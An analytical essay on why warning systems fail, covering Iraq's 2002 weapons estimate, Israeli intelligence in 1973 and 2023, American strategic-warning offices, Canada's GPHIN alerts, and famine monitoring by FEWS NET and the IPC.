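We cannot tell from Dahl's comparison how many disasters better warning would have prevented. The plots that police foil may be the clumsy ones, which leave more precise evidence and would have been easier to stop however warning was organized. His work makes it hard to claim that surprise always succeeds, but the most skilful attackers could still get through as often as Betts feared.

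### When a catastrophe can happen only once

Betts's article repeats a story about a researcher at the British Foreign Office who retired in 1950 after 47 years. The man reputedly said that worriers came to him every year predicting war and that he denied it each time, adding, "I was only wrong twice." He missed both world wars, although he was right about 96 percent of the time.

His record is absurd because it gives a quiet year the same weight as a world war. Even so, Britain survived both wars and could change its institutions afterwards. Betts concluded that people must learn some "tolerance for disaster", as Trujillo puts it. That is sensible advice for disasters from which a society can recover and learn, but it is of little use for a catastrophe that ends the society, such as a large enough nuclear war, because a missed warning would then mean losing everything that would have come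 later. Halving the yearly risk of such a catastrophe from 2 to 1 percent raises the chance of surviving fifty years from 36 to 61 percent, and the harder a disaster is to recover from, the less reason there is to treat that improvement as marginal.

A clean record is also poor evidence that the system works. If an observer thinks the yearly risk of disaster is equally likely to be 1 percent or 2 percent, fifty years without a disaster should raise the probability of the lower figure from 50 percent to only about 62 percent. Even this reassurance is doubtful if a miss would leave nobody alive to examine the record, because anyone able to examine it will find it clean. Reformers would have to learn from near misses, exercises and smaller disasters, which politicians find much easier to ignore than another Pearl Harbor.

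Handel's advice to prepare for having no warning is especially valuable here. A defence that works without notice and stops half of the disasters the warning system misses lowers a 2 percent yearly risk to 1 percent, the same reduction as halving the misses. His advice to mobilize when in doubt is harder to apply. A city can open its shelters on weak evidence and close them the next morning, but a government that launches nuclear missiles on the same evidence could cause the catastrophe it fears.

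## Whether separate agencies make separate mistakes: Iraq in 2002, Israel in 1973 and 2023

Although nobody can measure how often separate warning bodies fail together, investigators can sometimes find out what each one believed and where the belief came from. They had unusually good evidence in the case of Iraq. In September 2002 the Senate asked the US intelligence agencies for a joint assessment, in which the agencies recorded some of their disagreements along with their conclusions. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and did not find the weapons the agencies had described.

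In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. They did so in a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative assessment they produce together. "These assessments were all wrong", according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush had appointed to explain the failure.

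### The dispute over the aluminium tubes

In early 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy a very large number of tubes of a strong aluminium alloy. The CIA thought they were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium needed for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought Iraq wanted them as casings for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department.

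The Energy Department's specialists accepted that someone could build a centrifuge from the tubes, but thought it would be a poor one because the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick. A design that Iraq had built with German help before the 1991 Gulf War could separate uranium four to five times as well. To make one bomb a year from the new tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines, and it was ordering enough tubes for at least 100,000. No country seeking a bomb had ever run that many. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996.

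The CIA replied that Iraq would build whatever it could manage without foreign experts, even if the design was old and inefficient. It also argued that Iraq was demanding more precise tubes, and paying more for them, than rockets would justify. The Energy Department answered that inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision when they copy someone else's equipment. Iraq was paying up to $17.50 a tube, while an American manufacturer quoted the department $19.27 for a less precise one.

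The CIA seemed to have independent support from the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose analysts were the government's experts on conventional weapons. The center judged that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rockets, which the Energy Department had published in August 2001 in a report the analysts say they never received. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but in September 2002 the agency rejected the idea on the grounds that it already knew what the tubes were for.

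Further testing did not settle the argument, and a former senior official told the commission that the tests were "like throwing a lighted match into gasoline". In January 2003 the CIA's contractors spun some tubes, and the first results suggested that the tubes could not survive centrifuge speeds. The CIA blamed the test equipment. The contractors then issued a correction that supported the CIA, but the Energy Department rejected it.

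The commission concluded that this was largely a technical question whose answer was available at the time. Redundancy partly worked here, because a second body with different training examined the same tubes and got the answer right. The case also shows that a confirming opinion adds little when the person giving it has not seen the evidence.

### What the agencies' votes added up to

The agencies discussed the draft estimate at a single long meeting in late September. They took the following positions on the nuclear question.

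| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear program? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes, because of the tubes together with other purchases |
| National Security Agency and the satellite-imagery agency | Yes | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes, because of the other evidence |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | No | Not on the available evidence |

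Only the State Department's bureau dissented from the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding the program, but the phrase "most agencies" gave no sign that the others disagreed about why. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached the conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence and relied instead on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, its efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together, and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. A reader who accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and the CIA's view of the other evidence would have had to side with the State Department.

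The Energy Department's position may not have been entirely honest. Its analyst at the meeting denied any political pressure, but told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding. The uranium reports it relied on came from forged documents. One of them dated a meeting to Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday. The State Department's bureau told the other agencies in October 2002 that it had serious doubts about the documents, but the CIA's weapons analysts did not get copies for several months. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, recognized the forgeries as soon as it examined them.

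Counting agencies also gives each the same weight, whatever it knows. A senior intelligence official complained to the commission that the FBI had the same vote as the Energy Department. Suppose each of the six agencies in the table has a 70 percent chance of being right about the tubes, independently of the others, and that a reader starts out undecided. A vote of four to two then makes centrifuges about 84 percent likely. Now suppose the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had made a single judgment between them, and the two agencies that joined them had no technical analysis of their own. The four votes in favour then count as one opinion. The two votes against also count as one, because the State Department's bureau wrote that it "accepts the judgment of technical experts" at the Energy Department, as quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*.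 With one opinion on each side, the reader is back at 50 percent. If the Energy Department's nuclear specialists are instead right 85 percent of the time, the chance that the tubes are for centrifuges falls to about 29 percent.

These percentages are invented, but they show why leaders need to know where an agency's opinion came from. Six agencies voted, but perhaps two or three had studied the tubes independently.

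### Who read the dissents

The classified estimate did record the objections. Its opening summary, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]*, first states that Iraq has chemical and biological weapons and will probably have a nuclear one within the decade. A note in brackets then refers the reader to the State Department bureau's alternative view at the end of the summary. There, according to a comparison by the Carnegie Endowment, the bureau wrote that it "considers the available evidence inadequate" to show that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons. The estimate was about 90 pages long, and the agencies admitted on page 13 that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear program than they had before the Gulf War.

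*What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reported that the president received a one-page summary in early October 2002 that included the Energy and State Departments' dissenting view of the tubes. Tenet told The New York Times that "alternative views were shared" with the administration. But the CIA discounted the rocket explanation when it told senior officials about it, adding that it was probably an Iraqi cover story.

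The public learned much less. The version released in October 2002 left out the dissents of the Energy Department, the State Department and the Air Force, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), and used phrases such as "most analysts believe" where whole agencies had disagreed. A copy published by the Australian Parliament marks the missing words. This was partly due to clumsy editing. The White House had asked for an unclassified paper in May, four months before the Senate requested the estimate. When officials later tried to make the two documents match, they dropped qualifiers such as "we assess", which made judgments read like facts.

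Officials also left out the disagreement when they first spoke publicly about the tubes in September 2002, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a research group that helped make the dispute public. Several government analysts said they were under pressure to keep quiet.

Members of Congress could have read the classified estimate before they voted on the war. Bob Graham, chair of the Senate's intelligence committee, said that reading it led him to vote against, but few others drew the same conclusion. John McLaughlin, the CIA's acting head in 2004, argued that anyone who read the estimate "from cover to cover" would have found plenty to debate. This is a poor defence, because the estimate was meant for busy people, most of whom could be expected to stop at the summary.

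The dissenters had some effect. The State Department's bureau reviewed Secretary of State Colin Powell's February 2003 speech to the UN Security Council, and most of the passages it objected to were removed (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). But its doubts about the African uranium were missing from some later reports, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's own weapons declaration. It would be hard to show that printing the dissent more prominently would have prevented the war, since Vice President Dick Cheney had publicly asserted that Iraq had these weapons before the agencies finished the estimate. This closely resembles the dismissed warnings that Betts described, except that here the leaders were ignoring doubts about a danger instead of evidence for one.

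### Curveball

The agencies had no comparable argument about biological weapons. They stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had them, largely because they believed it had built mobile laboratories to make them. Almost all their information about these laboratories came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who made it up.

Curveball was talking to a foreign intelligence service, which would not let the Americans question him. The service passed its notes to the Defense Intelligence Agency's office for collecting reports from human sources, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Three other people supplied one report each, and one of them later retracted his story. Another was a known fabricator. The agency had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but had not recalled his report, so analysts kept using it. The agencies attributed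 their claims about the laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources".

A hundred reports from one informant are only one piece of evidence. McKee (2008), in *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures*, points out that such repetition makes an estimate look more precise than it is.

The agencies had several chances to discover the lie. Satellite pictures from 2001 showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trailers were supposed to use, but analysts decided Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still thought much of his story was true. That autumn, a representative of the service that handled him told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be making things up.

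The next events resembled the B-52 episode, in which everyone assumed that someone else had checked the missiles. The Defense Department's collectors saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether the source was reliable, but the analysts could judge only whether his story was technically plausible. The division chief did not think the lunchtime warning was very important because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. He told the commission that he could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

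His colleague did press the point at a CIA meeting in December 2002, arguing that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that the agency shouldn't rely on him. A weapons analyst argued just as strongly that his reports were detailed and accurate. The official who had called the meeting considered the analyst the expert on the case and played down the doubts in his written summary. The warnings never reached Powell, who used Curveball's story at the United Nations on 5 February 2003. Accounts of the last few weeks before the speech differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* describes an officer's claim that he warned Tenet by telephone and that Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet and McLaughlin said they did not recall such warnings. The CIA did not formally withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004.

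The CIA had a real dissenter on Curveball, though on no other question as important, and she disagreed with people in her own agency. Analysts at other agencies would have found it harder to object, because the CIA did not share its operational doubts about him with them.

### Where the shared premise came from

After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than any intelligence agency had thought. Ten years later the agencies were determined not to be fooled again, and they treated missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something, which made it hard for them to discover that they were wrong. Some analysts told the commission that only a very well-placed and reliable informant could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its program.

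The earlier miss had become a common cause of the later false alarm, because the agencies all remembered the same embarrassment. This kind of dependence is a problem for anyone designing a warning system, since it can arise even among agencies that share no staff, sources or budget.

Mistakes also spread from one subject to another. A senior chemical weapons analyst said that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little chemical weapons program. Then Curveball's reports arrived, and they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Satellite pictures seemed to confirm this by showing more and more activity at suspected sites during 2002. But the government had more than doubled its photography of Iraqi weapons targets since 2001 without making this clear to the analysts, so some of the apparent increase in activity may have come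 only from the larger number of pictures.

Several allied governments also believed that Iraq had these weapons, which reassured the Americans more than it should have. Intelligence services had been exchanging reports, and sometimes analysis, without identifying their sources, so two services could confirm each other's beliefs while relying on the same person. The commission called the result "groupthink" on an international scale. But the allies also made some judgments of their own. British intelligence found no definite evidence that the tubes were for the nuclear program, a more cautious view than that of most American agencies.

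The Senate's intelligence committee came to a similar conclusion in July 2004. It blamed a "collective presumption" that Iraq had the weapons, which led officials to treat ambiguous evidence as proof. It also criticized the CIA for sometimes paying too little attention to other agencies' dissents. The WMD Commission wrote that "most analysts were thinking the same thing" about Iraq, whereas before the September 11 attacks agencies had not known what other agencies knew.

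The agencies also served the same president, and investigators disagree about how much that mattered. The commission and the Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts into changing their judgments, but three Democratic senators on the committee thought officials had pressured analysts through public statements and by repeatedly sending them back to revise their work. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that nobody could judge the commission's advice to push the agencies harder without knowing whether the White House had already pushed them too hard.

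Asking analysts whether they gave in to pressure is a weak test. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner 2008) distinguishes direct interference from tacit signals about which conclusions would be welcome, and an analyst who responds to such signals may not feel forced. McKee argues that competition between agencies cannot limit errors when they all serve one decision-maker, because they will compete to support that person's theory. This is too strong, since two departments under the same president rejected the CIA's view of the tubes, but it fits the Energy Department's reluctance to dissent on the larger question.

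The WMD Commission recommended more competitive analysis, including groups "licensed to be troublesome", but called such groups an incomplete solution. Another chapter of its report, *Leadership and Management*, praises separate agency cultures for testing one another's hypotheses, then calls for managers who would each direct all the intelligence work on one subject. Such managers, like a single director, are compatible with separate agency cultures if they gather the evidence and leave the agencies to judge it.

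### Israel's single assessor in 1973

Israel had much less redundancy when Egypt and Syria attacked it on 6 October 1973. The army's intelligence directorate wrote the national estimate almost alone. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, ran agents abroad but had no research department that could challenge the army's analysts, and the Foreign Ministry's researchers had little influence.

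Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis call this belief "the Concept". On 5 October 1973, with Egyptian forces in position along the Suez Canal, its analysts acknowledged that the deployment looked offensive but still rated the probability of war as low.

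One junior officer, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov of the intelligence branch of the army's Southern Command, had disagreed. At the start of October he wrote two papers arguing that Egypt's large military exercise could be a cover for war, but his superior did not pass them to headquarters. The most useful warning came through the Mossad, whose chief, Zvi Zamir, flew to London to meet Ashraf Marwan, a well-connected Egyptian informant. Marwan told him late on 5 October that the war would begin the next day. Israel's leaders had the message before dawn and began to mobilize, but the attack came that afternoon, before most of the reserves could reach the front.

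A commission led by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, investigated the failure. In 1974 it called for pluralism in intelligence assessment, including a research unit in the Mossad, a stronger one in the Foreign Ministry, and an intelligence adviser to the prime minister. Israel created or strengthened the research units. Military intelligence also set up a small devil's-advocate office, whose officers can send their papers to the head of the directorate.

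These reforms were sensible for an army that had not circulated Siman-Tov's papers, but it is less clear that they would have led analysts to abandon the Concept. Marwan had supplied some of the Egyptian material behind it, and a research department at the Mossad would have read the same documents, so it might well have agreed with military intelligence.

### Israel's several assessors in 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. This time Israel had more than one agency watching Hamas. Military intelligence intercepted communications and studied Hamas as an army. The Shin Bet, the internal security service, ran informants in Gaza and answered to the prime minister rather than the military. These different methods and superiors are roughly what defenders of redundancy ask for.

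Army intelligence and the Shin Bet both believed that Hamas was deterred. In February 2025 the army published the main findings of its inquiry and acknowledged that its intelligence officers had thought for years that Hamas wanted calm in Gaza and was neither willing nor able to mount a large invasion. The Shin Bet published a summary of its inquiry the following month. It admitted that it too had failed to give warning, but also blamed government policy, including the decision to let Qatari money flow into Gaza. Many of Israel's political leaders had also believed that Hamas was deterred and had based that policy on this belief.

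Hamas had given both agencies the same reasons to believe it. It stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another Gaza group, Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023, and it seemed to want work permits for Gaza's labourers. An enemy that behaves peacefully misleads informants, interceptors and ministers alike. Varying the agencies' methods does not help much against this, because the agencies would still be gathering evidence of the same deceptive behaviour.

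The agencies had also seen evidence that should have worried them. In 2022 Israeli intelligence obtained a detailed Hamas plan for overrunning the border, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall", and the Shin Bet had also received versions of it. Officers in both organizations treated the plan as something Hamas wanted to do but could not do soon, and neither organization based its warnings on it.

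Some people did object. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, the army's interception service, wrote that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Young soldiers who watched the border through cameras reported unusual training near the fence, but their commanders did not act on these reports. None of these specific warnings went higher than a colonel.

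General warnings did reach the prime minister. The army confirmed in 2024 that military intelligence had sent Benjamin Netanyahu four letters between March and July 2023 about how Israel's enemies viewed its internal political crisis. His office replied that none of them had warned of an attack from Gaza. Netanyahu thus heard that Israel looked weak, while the people who could have told him where an attack might come were arguing with their own officers. On the night before the attack, army and Shin Bet commanders discussed signs of unusual activity, including Hamas phones switching to Israeli SIM cards. They decided that an exercise was the more likely explanation, and the Shin Bet sent a small team south.

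The Agranat reforms gave little protection in 2023. The Mossad works mostly abroad and Gaza was not its main concern, so its research department added less redundancy on this danger than it appeared to on an organization chart. The devil's-advocate office did not change the belief either. It could disagree with military intelligence but had no power to order more soldiers to the fence.

Much of this account comes from organizations describing their own failure. In November 2025 a panel under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, judged some of the army's inquiries inadequate and described a systemic failure that went back years. By the end of 2025 the government had not appointed a state commission of inquiry, the kind of independent body that Agranat led. Without one, the published findings are better evidence about what officers believed than about what ministers knew or wanted to hear.

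### How often dissenters are right

Siman-Tov, the State Department's bureau and the analyst in Unit 8200 all look prescient, but investigators went looking for dissent after the majority had turned out to be wrong. Commissions don't search for junior officers who predicted wars that never came, so these cases don't show that leaders should listen to whoever disagrees.

Studying only failures can make dissenters look more reliable than they are. Suppose agencies produce 200 estimates and the majority gets 20 wrong. Dissents accompany 60 of the estimates, and the majority is wrong in 12 of those 60. An investigator who studies only the 20 failures will find a correct dissent in 12 of them. But the dissenters were right in only 12 of their 60 cases, and a leader who always followed them would have made 48 mistakes in those cases instead of 12.

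In the same figures, the majority is wrong in 20 percent of disputed estimates but only about 6 percent of undisputed ones (8 out of 140). A dissent therefore gives a leader good reason to ask for the evidence behind both views before acting. In the case of the tubes, that would have meant asking the Army's analysts how wide an Iraqi rocket was.

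## Whether a lead office carries warnings or blocks them

Lieutenant Siman-Tov's papers on Egypt stayed in Southern Command in 1973 because one superior did not send them on. A government that puts one office in charge of warning has to decide whether that office can block other people's warnings in the same way. A lead office can be a coordinator, which gathers evidence from other bodies and presses warnings on the people who can act, but cannot stop anyone else from issuing one. Or it can be a gatekeeper, which must approve a warning before it goes out. The organization chart may look the same in both cases, and a small change in approval rules can turn one kind of office into the other.

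### The American warning staff

In 1950, American intelligence agencies formed a joint Watch Committee to look for signs that the Soviet Union or its allies were about to attack. Four years later they gave it a permanent staff, the National Indications Center. According to the CIA's *Monitoring of War Indicators*, the committee's members were generals and senior colonels, or their equivalents, from the main agencies. They met weekly in quiet times and perhaps daily in a crisis, and the center's staff of 25 kept watch between meetings.

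An analyst who writes daily reports tries to work out what an enemy most probably intends. The CIA's *Watchman for All Seasons* describes warning as different work that involves "the steady contemplation, and sometimes the courageous advocacy of ominous cases". Cynthia Grabo, who specialized in warning from 1949 until 1980, made the fullest argument for a separate staff in a handbook later published as *Anticipating Surprise*. She thought warning depended on long, detailed research that people with daily deadlines had no time to do, and that a majority vote among analysts was a poor way to arrive at a warning.

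The Watch Committee worked by agreement, which made it hard to argue courageously for a position. In March 1975 the agencies replaced the committee and its center with the Strategic Warning Staff. The CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975), a memorandum from that month, mentions heavy criticism of the old "least common denominator approach". The new staff had ten analysts on loan from seven organizations, which had to give it all their relevant information. It would ask the agencies for contributions but could offer its own interpretation, noting any major disagreement. This made it a coordinator, since it could contradict the agencies but could not stop them from stating their own views.

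However, the staff's own warnings normally went to the Director of Central Intelligence, who would notify the president "or take such other action as he deems necessary". That wording allowed the director to hold a warning back. When time was short, the head of the warning effort could write directly to the president and send the director a copy. This exception makes sense when an army is on the move, but a slow danger seldom looks urgent enough to justify going around one's superior.

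At the end of the 1970s the director gave the job to a more senior official, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning. The post's best-known success came in July 1990, when Iraq was massing troops near Kuwait and several Arab leaders assured Washington that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. Charles Allen, who then held the post, put the chance of an Iraqi attack at better than 60 percent on 25 July, and on 1 August he warned that it was coming. Iraq invaded the next day. Allen could send these warnings without the other agencies' agreement, but many of his readers still believed Saddam was bluffing.

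### A specialist's job or everyone's

The CIA's analysts had long favoured a different arrangement. In guidance quoted in a paper by Jack Davis, a veteran of the agency, their directorate said that "every analyst is a warning analyst" and that good analytic practice was the best way to ensure good warning. The case for this is reasonable. Someone who has studied the Iraqi army for ten years is more likely than a generalist to recognize an odd movement of fuel trucks. A separate warning staff may also encourage the country experts to think that warning is somebody else's job.

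But analysts can easily neglect a duty that all of them share. Managers judge them mostly on their regular reports, and an analyst who has explained for years why a government behaves cautiously may be the last to accept that it no longer does. Mary McCarthy, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning in the mid-1990s, defended a dedicated warning system in a 1998 article subtitled "Disaster Looms". John Gentry and Joseph Gordon also favoured specialists in their 2019 history of the subject. RIEAS's notice of the book, *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, calls strategic warning "frequently misunderstood and underappreciated".

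The two sides partly have different tasks in mind. Proctor (2024) divides warning into four functions. Exploratory warning looks for new threats, transition warning follows known ones closely, and dynamic warning supports decisions during a crisis. Explicit warning ensures that people with authority to act hear the warning and find it persuasive. Country experts can do much of the first three, and probably do them better than a small central staff. Explicit warning requires access to senior officials and a willingness to annoy them, which an analyst three levels down usually lacks. Davis wanted to go further and make strategic warning a responsibility of the whole government, arguing that intelligence officers alone could not ensure that anyone used it.

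In 2011 the office of the Director of National Intelligence abolished the warning post and left the work to the officers responsible for each region or subject. Not everyone thought this had solved the problem, and *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders* (Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues, 2018) included a chapter on "reconstituting" strategic warning.

The record before and after the abolition does not settle the dispute. The post existed in September 2001 but did not prevent the intelligence failure before the attacks. Ten years after the post was abolished, American agencies gave months of accurate warning that Russia would invade Ukraine. But many analysts were already watching Russia's army, and the president wanted to hear about it. A warning specialist should matter most for a danger that few people are watching and no leader has asked about, so the Ukrainian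 case is weak evidence of whether the post was useful.

### How Canada's alerts stopped

Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) searches the world's news for signs of disease and other threats to health. It started in 1997 as a joint project with the World Health Organization (WHO). According to Bloodworth, Breton and Gully (2021), *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report*, software collects about 7,000 articles a day and discards half. Analysts who between them read nine languages go through the rest.

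The analysts had two main ways to pass on what they found. A daily report went to just under 500 officials, all in Canada. An alert, an email with a link to a single article about an event abroad, went to 982 people, more than half of them outside Canada. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, Auditor General Karen Hogan said an alert "makes you pause, stop what you're doing, go investigate".

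For most of its history, GPHIN had no written procedure for alerts. In the autumn of 2018, the branch in charge of the network began reviewing how it approved them. According to a government answer on openparliament.ca (2020), the branch decided to require a vice-president's approval so that senior officials would know what the network was publishing. Analysts could still approve the daily report themselves. The auditors date the change to 2018, while the review panel dates it to early 2019, perhaps because the agency made the decision in 2018 and carried it out in 2019. The panel found staff emails from April 2019 discussing the coming change, but no formal instruction.

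The table combines figures from the auditors with figures from the panel's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (Public Health Agency of Canada, 2021).

| Year | Alerts |
|---|---|
| 2009, during the H1N1 influenza pandemic | 887 |
| 2013, during an outbreak of H7N9 influenza | 198 |
| 2015 to 2018 | 21 to 61 a year |
| 2019 | 1 |
| 2020 | 2 |

The managers had reasons for wanting more control. Some feared that foreign readers would take an alert for the official position of the Canadian government, and a few people told the panel that some alerts had been premature or unnecessary. The word "alert" added to the risk of misunderstanding, because in WHO guidance it means an event that has been verified and assessed and requires a response, whereas GPHIN's alerts were only partly verified. Yet the panel found that some of the senior managers directly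 above the network could not describe what alerts were for or who received them.

At 10:30 p.m. on 30 December 2019, the analyst on duty noticed news of a pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan, which appeared in the next morning's daily report. On 1 January the network's management sent a special report to the heads of the Public Health Agency, who informed other departments the same day. No alert ever went out. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures* (2021) found that the outbreak met the agency's own criteria for an alert. Officials replied that an alert was unnecessary because other sources had already spread the news, and that the analysts had not proposed one.

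That last point is hard to weigh. A speaking note for officials, published by the House of Commons of Canada (2021), denies that anyone ever told GPHIN to stop or slow its "information gathering and sharing". The panel thought it clear that someone had given "some form of direction" to pause alerts. Both can be true if "sharing" includes the daily report, but subscribers abroad did not get that report.

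The panel learned of three recent alerts that analysts had recommended but that never went out. The team withdrew one because new information contradicted it, and reporting by local health authorities made another unnecessary. A director general stopped the third, and the panel received no explanation. One unexplained refusal does not suggest that the office routinely blocks warnings, but a veto can also discourage people from proposing them. Suppose a team sends out 36 alerts a year. A new approver refuses three out of four drafts and takes days over each, so the team drafts only the four most important. Only one goes out, so subscribers lose 35 alerts, but an investigator would find just three refusals on file.

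The evidence from Canada fits this pattern but doesn't prove that it explains the silence about Wuhan. The analysts may have agreed that the news was already out. But Bloodworth and colleagues concluded that the decision to raise the approval level had distressed the team and that its "corrosive effect" was still apparent two years later. By then the agency had a written procedure. Analysts discuss with the senior epidemiologist whether an event is unusual, how serious it is and whether it could spread across borders, among other things. They then explain their reasons to a director, who decides. The panel suggested that the team's own manager might be senior enough to decide.

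The missing alert probably did Canada itself little harm. The panel saw no evidence that GPHIN could have found the outbreak sooner, and the agency's leaders knew about it within two days. Their trouble came in the next step, assessing the risk. The agency prepared five rapid risk assessments between January and mid-March 2020, and the first four rated the likely impact as low. The auditors found that the method, which was still being piloted, measured the risk on a given day and was not designed to assess whether the disease could become a pandemic.

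A stronger lead office might have helped here. The agency had 82 surveillance systems and divided risk assessment among its programs by disease or by how a disease spreads. An unidentified disease could therefore fall outside every program, and no team had the job of coordinating the assessments. The panel recommended a central Risk Assessment Office under the chief public health officer to request and combine them. It also recommended making it easier for analysts to send out early signals, which does not conflict with centralizing risk assessment.

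### ProMED and the rule on unofficial reports

ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, also picked up the Wuhan outbreak on 30 December. It is run by the non-profit International Society for Infectious Diseases, and its volunteer experts send outbreak reports to nearly 80,000 subscribers. That night it told them about an urgent notice from Wuhan's health authorities on pneumonia of unknown cause, and asked for more information. ProMED had no verified diagnosis and did not claim to have one. Its moderators could publish a report as a question, without asking whether a government would endorse it.

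The WHO's news-scanning system picked up the ProMED report the next day, and on 1 January the organization asked China for details. It could not have acted on such a report under the International Health Regulations of 1969, which were in force until 2007. Those rules required countries to notify the WHO of only three diseases (cholera, plague and yellow fever) and let it use only what governments officially reported. A government that feared for its trade or tourism could therefore keep the WHO from acting by not reporting an outbreak.

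After the SARS epidemic of 2003, governments rewrote the International Health Regulations. The new version, adopted in 2005 and in force since 2007, allows the WHO to ask a country to confirm or deny an outbreak on the basis of unofficial reports. Countries must still report outbreaks, but the WHO no longer has to wait for their reports before asking questions. Monitoring by the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) during SARS helped bring about this change, so it is odd that the network's own alerts later needed approval before they could be sent.

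The rule does not help if nothing reaches the public. ProMED, GPHIN and the Canadian company BlueDot all identified the outbreak on the same day, but they work largely from published reports, and all three would probably have missed it if the news had not got out of Wuhan. The networks also feed one another. HealthMap, an automated system in Boston, takes in ProMED's reports, and GPHIN supplies about a fifth of the input to the WHO's system. Bloodworth and colleagues praised this collection of systems for its "redundancies and safety nets". It protects well against an official in Ottawa refusing to approve an email, but much less well when an official in Wuhan keeps doctors from talking.

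### Two famine monitors with different masters

The two main international systems for monitoring famine overlap a great deal. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) created the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985, after famines in Africa. Its analysts use data on weather, harvests, prices and conflict to project hunger months ahead. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) began in Somalia in 2004 and is now a partnership of UN agencies, charities and other bodies, including FEWS NET.

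The IPC sorts areas into five phases, and the fifth is famine. An area reaches famine when at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger or hunger combined with disease. In most countries, a working group of officials, UN staff and aid workers agrees on the phases. If the evidence points to famine, a committee of outside experts reviews it. FEWS NET uses the same scale but can publish its own conclusions without waiting for the working group to agree.

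This difference mattered in Sudan in 2024. The government, which had a leading role in the country's working group, denied that there was a famine. FEWS NET's analysts concluded that there was famine in the Zamzam camp for displaced people in Darfur, and on 1 August the IPC's outside experts found that conclusion plausible. In December the government withdrew from the IPC system just before the experts reported famine in more places.

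FEWS NET showed a different weakness in the same month. In November, its *Famine (IPC Phase 5) will likely occur in North Gaza* (2024) had warned that famine would become the most likely outcome there unless food supplies rose dramatically. On 23 December, FEWS NET issued a stronger alert. The next day Jack Lew, the American ambassador to Israel, publicly called it irresponsible and inaccurate. Hours later the alert disappeared from FEWS NET's site, and a USAID spokesperson told Jewish Insider (2024) that the network had taken it down "until further notice" to correct its population data. USAID confirmed to the Associated Press that it had asked for the withdrawal, according to PBS News' *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning*.

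The dispute was about how many people were left. FEWS NET had used an estimate of 65,000 to 75,000, and many of them had fled in the preceding weeks. FEWS NET said that its finding would hold even if only 10,000 remained, according to the Associated Press report *Aid Groups Express Concern as US Says it Pushed Retraction*, carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. This is possible because the famine threshold is a death rate, equal to about 14 deaths a day among 70,000 people or 2 a day among 10,000. But Lew's objection was not frivolous, because the number of people also affects how far a given quantity of food will go. A dozen trucks that would leave 70,000 people starving could do a good deal for 10,000.

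USAID said that it had reviewed the report before publication and asked FEWS NET to explain how the uncertainty affected its forecast. That was a reasonable request from an expert reader, and meeting it would have strengthened the alert. Removing the alert went much further. Kenneth Roth, a human rights expert, objected in Common Dreams that the point of such an office was to have assessments "untainted by political considerations". Readers of a published correction would have learned both that FEWS NET expected famine and that its population figure was doubtful.

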